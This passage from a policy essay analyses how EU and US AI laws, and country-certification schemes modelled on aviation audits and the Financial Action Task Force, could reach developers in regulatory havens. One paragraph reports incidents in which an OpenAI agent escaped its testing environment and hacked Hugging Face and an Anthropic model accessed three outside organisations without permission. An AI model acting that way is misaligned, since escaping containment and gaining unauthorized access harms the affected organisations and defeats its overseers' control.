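- sending the system's output to people in the EU.

Apollo argues that the exemption for scientific research is narrow. It covers only systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, which Apollo distinguishes from research aimed at a product. A model built to study how a fruit fly walks would qualify, but one that helps build next year's chatbot would not.

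Even if the courts accepted all of this, each of the four routes would still require some connection with Europe. An American developer with an office in Dublin has that connection as soon as its engineers there log in to the internal model, but a developer whose researchers all worked in Johor, and who kept the model's output there, would have none. Apollo's reading would therefore cover internal deployment by today's leading companies much better than internal deployment in a haven.

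The first test of these limits is under way. In October 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the AI Office had asked companies about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, the questions to those two companies concern incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations without permission. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office thought them insufficient.

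Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts testing before release unless it takes place in real-world conditions, and a test in which an agent leaves the laboratory and breaks into a real company is hard to classify. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell in Europe and had disclosed what happened. If the AI Office has difficulty with them, it would have much more with a developer in a haven that disclosed nothing.

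California's law explicitly covers internal use, since its definition of catastrophic risk includes harm from a developer's own use of a model (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). If a large developer moved its researchers to Malaysia but kept its Californian customers, the state could still demand the regular summaries of its internal risk assessments. The company could reply that California has no authority over work done in Malaysia, and a court would have to decide. New York's wording is less helpful to regulators because it applies to models developed, deployed or operating in New York, which would exclude a model developed and used only in Malaysia.

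If Congress required developers to wait before using a new model internally, but applied the rule only to work in the United States, a developer could avoid it by doing the work abroad. Congress could instead bar a company from selling any model in America unless it observed the wait everywhere. The pork case offers some support for such a rule, but the connection is looser, because that case concerned how a product for sale was made, while this rule would cover internal models that are never sold. To check compliance, regulators would depend on employees willing to report a breach, records of how the company had used its chips, and inspectors whom the host government allowed in.

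### Open weights published from abroad

The last developer trains its model in Malaysia and publishes the weights online for free. Offering the model as a free download does not put the developer outside the EU's AI Act. Article 3(3) defines providers to include companies that place a model on the market "whether for payment or free of charge", and the Commission counts offering a model for download as placing it on the market.

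Providers of open-source models may not have to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, or appoint a European representative. But they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, and the exemptions end once a model poses systemic risk. A developer in Malaysia that published a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations would have the same EU obligations as OpenAI.

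The rules would be hard to enforce against the developer, which has no sales for the Commission to stop. The Commission could fine it up to €15 million even if it had no revenue, but would have to find assets in Europe to seize. It could also press Hugging Face and similar sites to take the model down, but that would not remove the copies that thousands of people might already have. A developer can stop selling access to a dangerous model that runs on its own computers, as Anthropic did in June when it switched off two models, but nobody can cut off access to published weights in this way.

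The developer might also exclude Europeans in the licence, as Meta has done. The duties would then pass to whichever company brought the model to the European market. A small German firm that built a product on the model could be responsible for documenting a training run it had never seen. Careful businesses would probably avoid the model, but the licence and the law would probably not stop criminals from using it to write malicious software.

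The American laws also reserve their heavier duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a company that gives its model away may never earn that much. If training its model took more than 10²⁶ operations, it would have some lighter transparency duties in California and New York, but it would not have to publish a safety framework or hire an auditor.

Open-weight models released from a haven would probably trail the best models, but they could still make an ability widely available despite a rule meant to keep it out of circulation permanently. Governments can do the most about such a model before its release, by controlling access to the chips used to train it or by working through the government of the country where the developer works.

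### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and co-authors, proposes a way to put pressure on that government. An international AI organisation would certify countries rather than companies or models. To earn a certificate, a country would have to show that it supervised its own developers to an agreed standard. Members could then ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and stop exporting specialised chips to those countries. The organisation could also make both bans a condition of certification, so a country that kept up this trade with a haven would risk losing its own certificate.

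Inspections and a chip ban would cover much of what market-access laws miss. An inspector would check whether Malaysia supervised everything its developers did, including the models they kept to themselves. The chip ban would also be effective against a developer that published its weights and had nothing to sell.

Aviation is one model for the scheme. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets safety standards and audits how well each country's authorities enforce them. The United States makes its own assessment and acts on it. When it downgraded India in January 2014, Indian airlines could keep their existing American flights but not add any. India hired more inspectors and got its rating back in April 2015. Mexico lost its rating in May 2021 and took more than two years to recover it.

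Trager and his co-authors also draw on the Financial Action Task Force, a group of governments that fights money laundering. It has no treaty and cannot fine anyone, but it publishes lists of countries with weak controls, which makes banks elsewhere more cautious about dealing with them. The United Arab Emirates was on its "grey list" from March 2022 until February 2024, when the group accepted that the country had improved its supervision. The UAE is also a possible AI haven, so its response is an encouraging sign that similar pressure could work for AI.

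The earlier game, in which two countries competed for one developer, shows the effect on host governments. Each country gained 0.5 by weakening its rules, whatever the other did. If losing its certificate reduced a country's payoff by more than 0.5, it would do better to keep its rules. The penalty would not have to be severe, since 0.5 is a third of the 1.5 each country received by sharing the developer under strict rules. The developer would also have less reason to move to a haven, because it could no longer buy chips or sell to members from there.

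The import ban would be the hardest part to enforce because customs officers can't easily tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a pump, especially if the model was a free download. A narrower ban, covering only access to the models and products openly built on them, would be easier to enforce but would put less pressure on the haven.

Later proposals are harsher towards countries that stay out. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and try to keep chips away from non-members. They could also act against any country that seemed to be building superintelligence, using sabotage or military force as a last resort. The draft goes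 further than Trager's scheme, which treats non-members as poor trading partners, because the institute sees a non-member with enough chips as a possible threat to everyone.

### Countries left outside

The main objection to such clubs is that rich countries would write the standards and poorer ones would be penalized for failing them. The finance model gives grounds for concern, since an IMF working paper by Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated that grey-listing a country reduces its capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. An AI version could do harm far out of proportion to the risk. Kenya has no frontier developer and few officials who could supervise one. Under a broad import ban, a Kenyan flower grower that sorted roses with locally made software might lose its European customers because Kenya had failed an inspection about frontier training.

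Careful design would address much of this. Members could apply the ban only to models trained above a high threshold. A country without large data centres could then earn its certificate by passing a short law against unapproved frontier training and letting inspectors confirm that none was taking place. Richer members could pay to train its officials. A Kenyan company that used a model from a certified country would need no approval.

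Poorer countries also lack free access to technology without a club. The United States already decides who may buy advanced chips, changes the rules when it likes, and offers a refused country no appeal. A club with published standards and a vote for each member could treat poorer countries better if the chip-producing countries agreed to be bound by its decisions, though they have given little sign that they would.

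The objection remains strong for a country that wants to build its own frontier models. India refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because it allowed five countries to keep nuclear weapons and denied them to everyone else, and India could object in much the same way to an AI club run by the countries that already have the leading developers. Nuclear suppliers restricted nuclear trade with India for decades, then exempted it in 2008 at the urging of the United States, which wanted India as a partner. A large emerging economy that stayed outside an AI club might get similar terms, but a country as small as El Salvador almost certainly would not.
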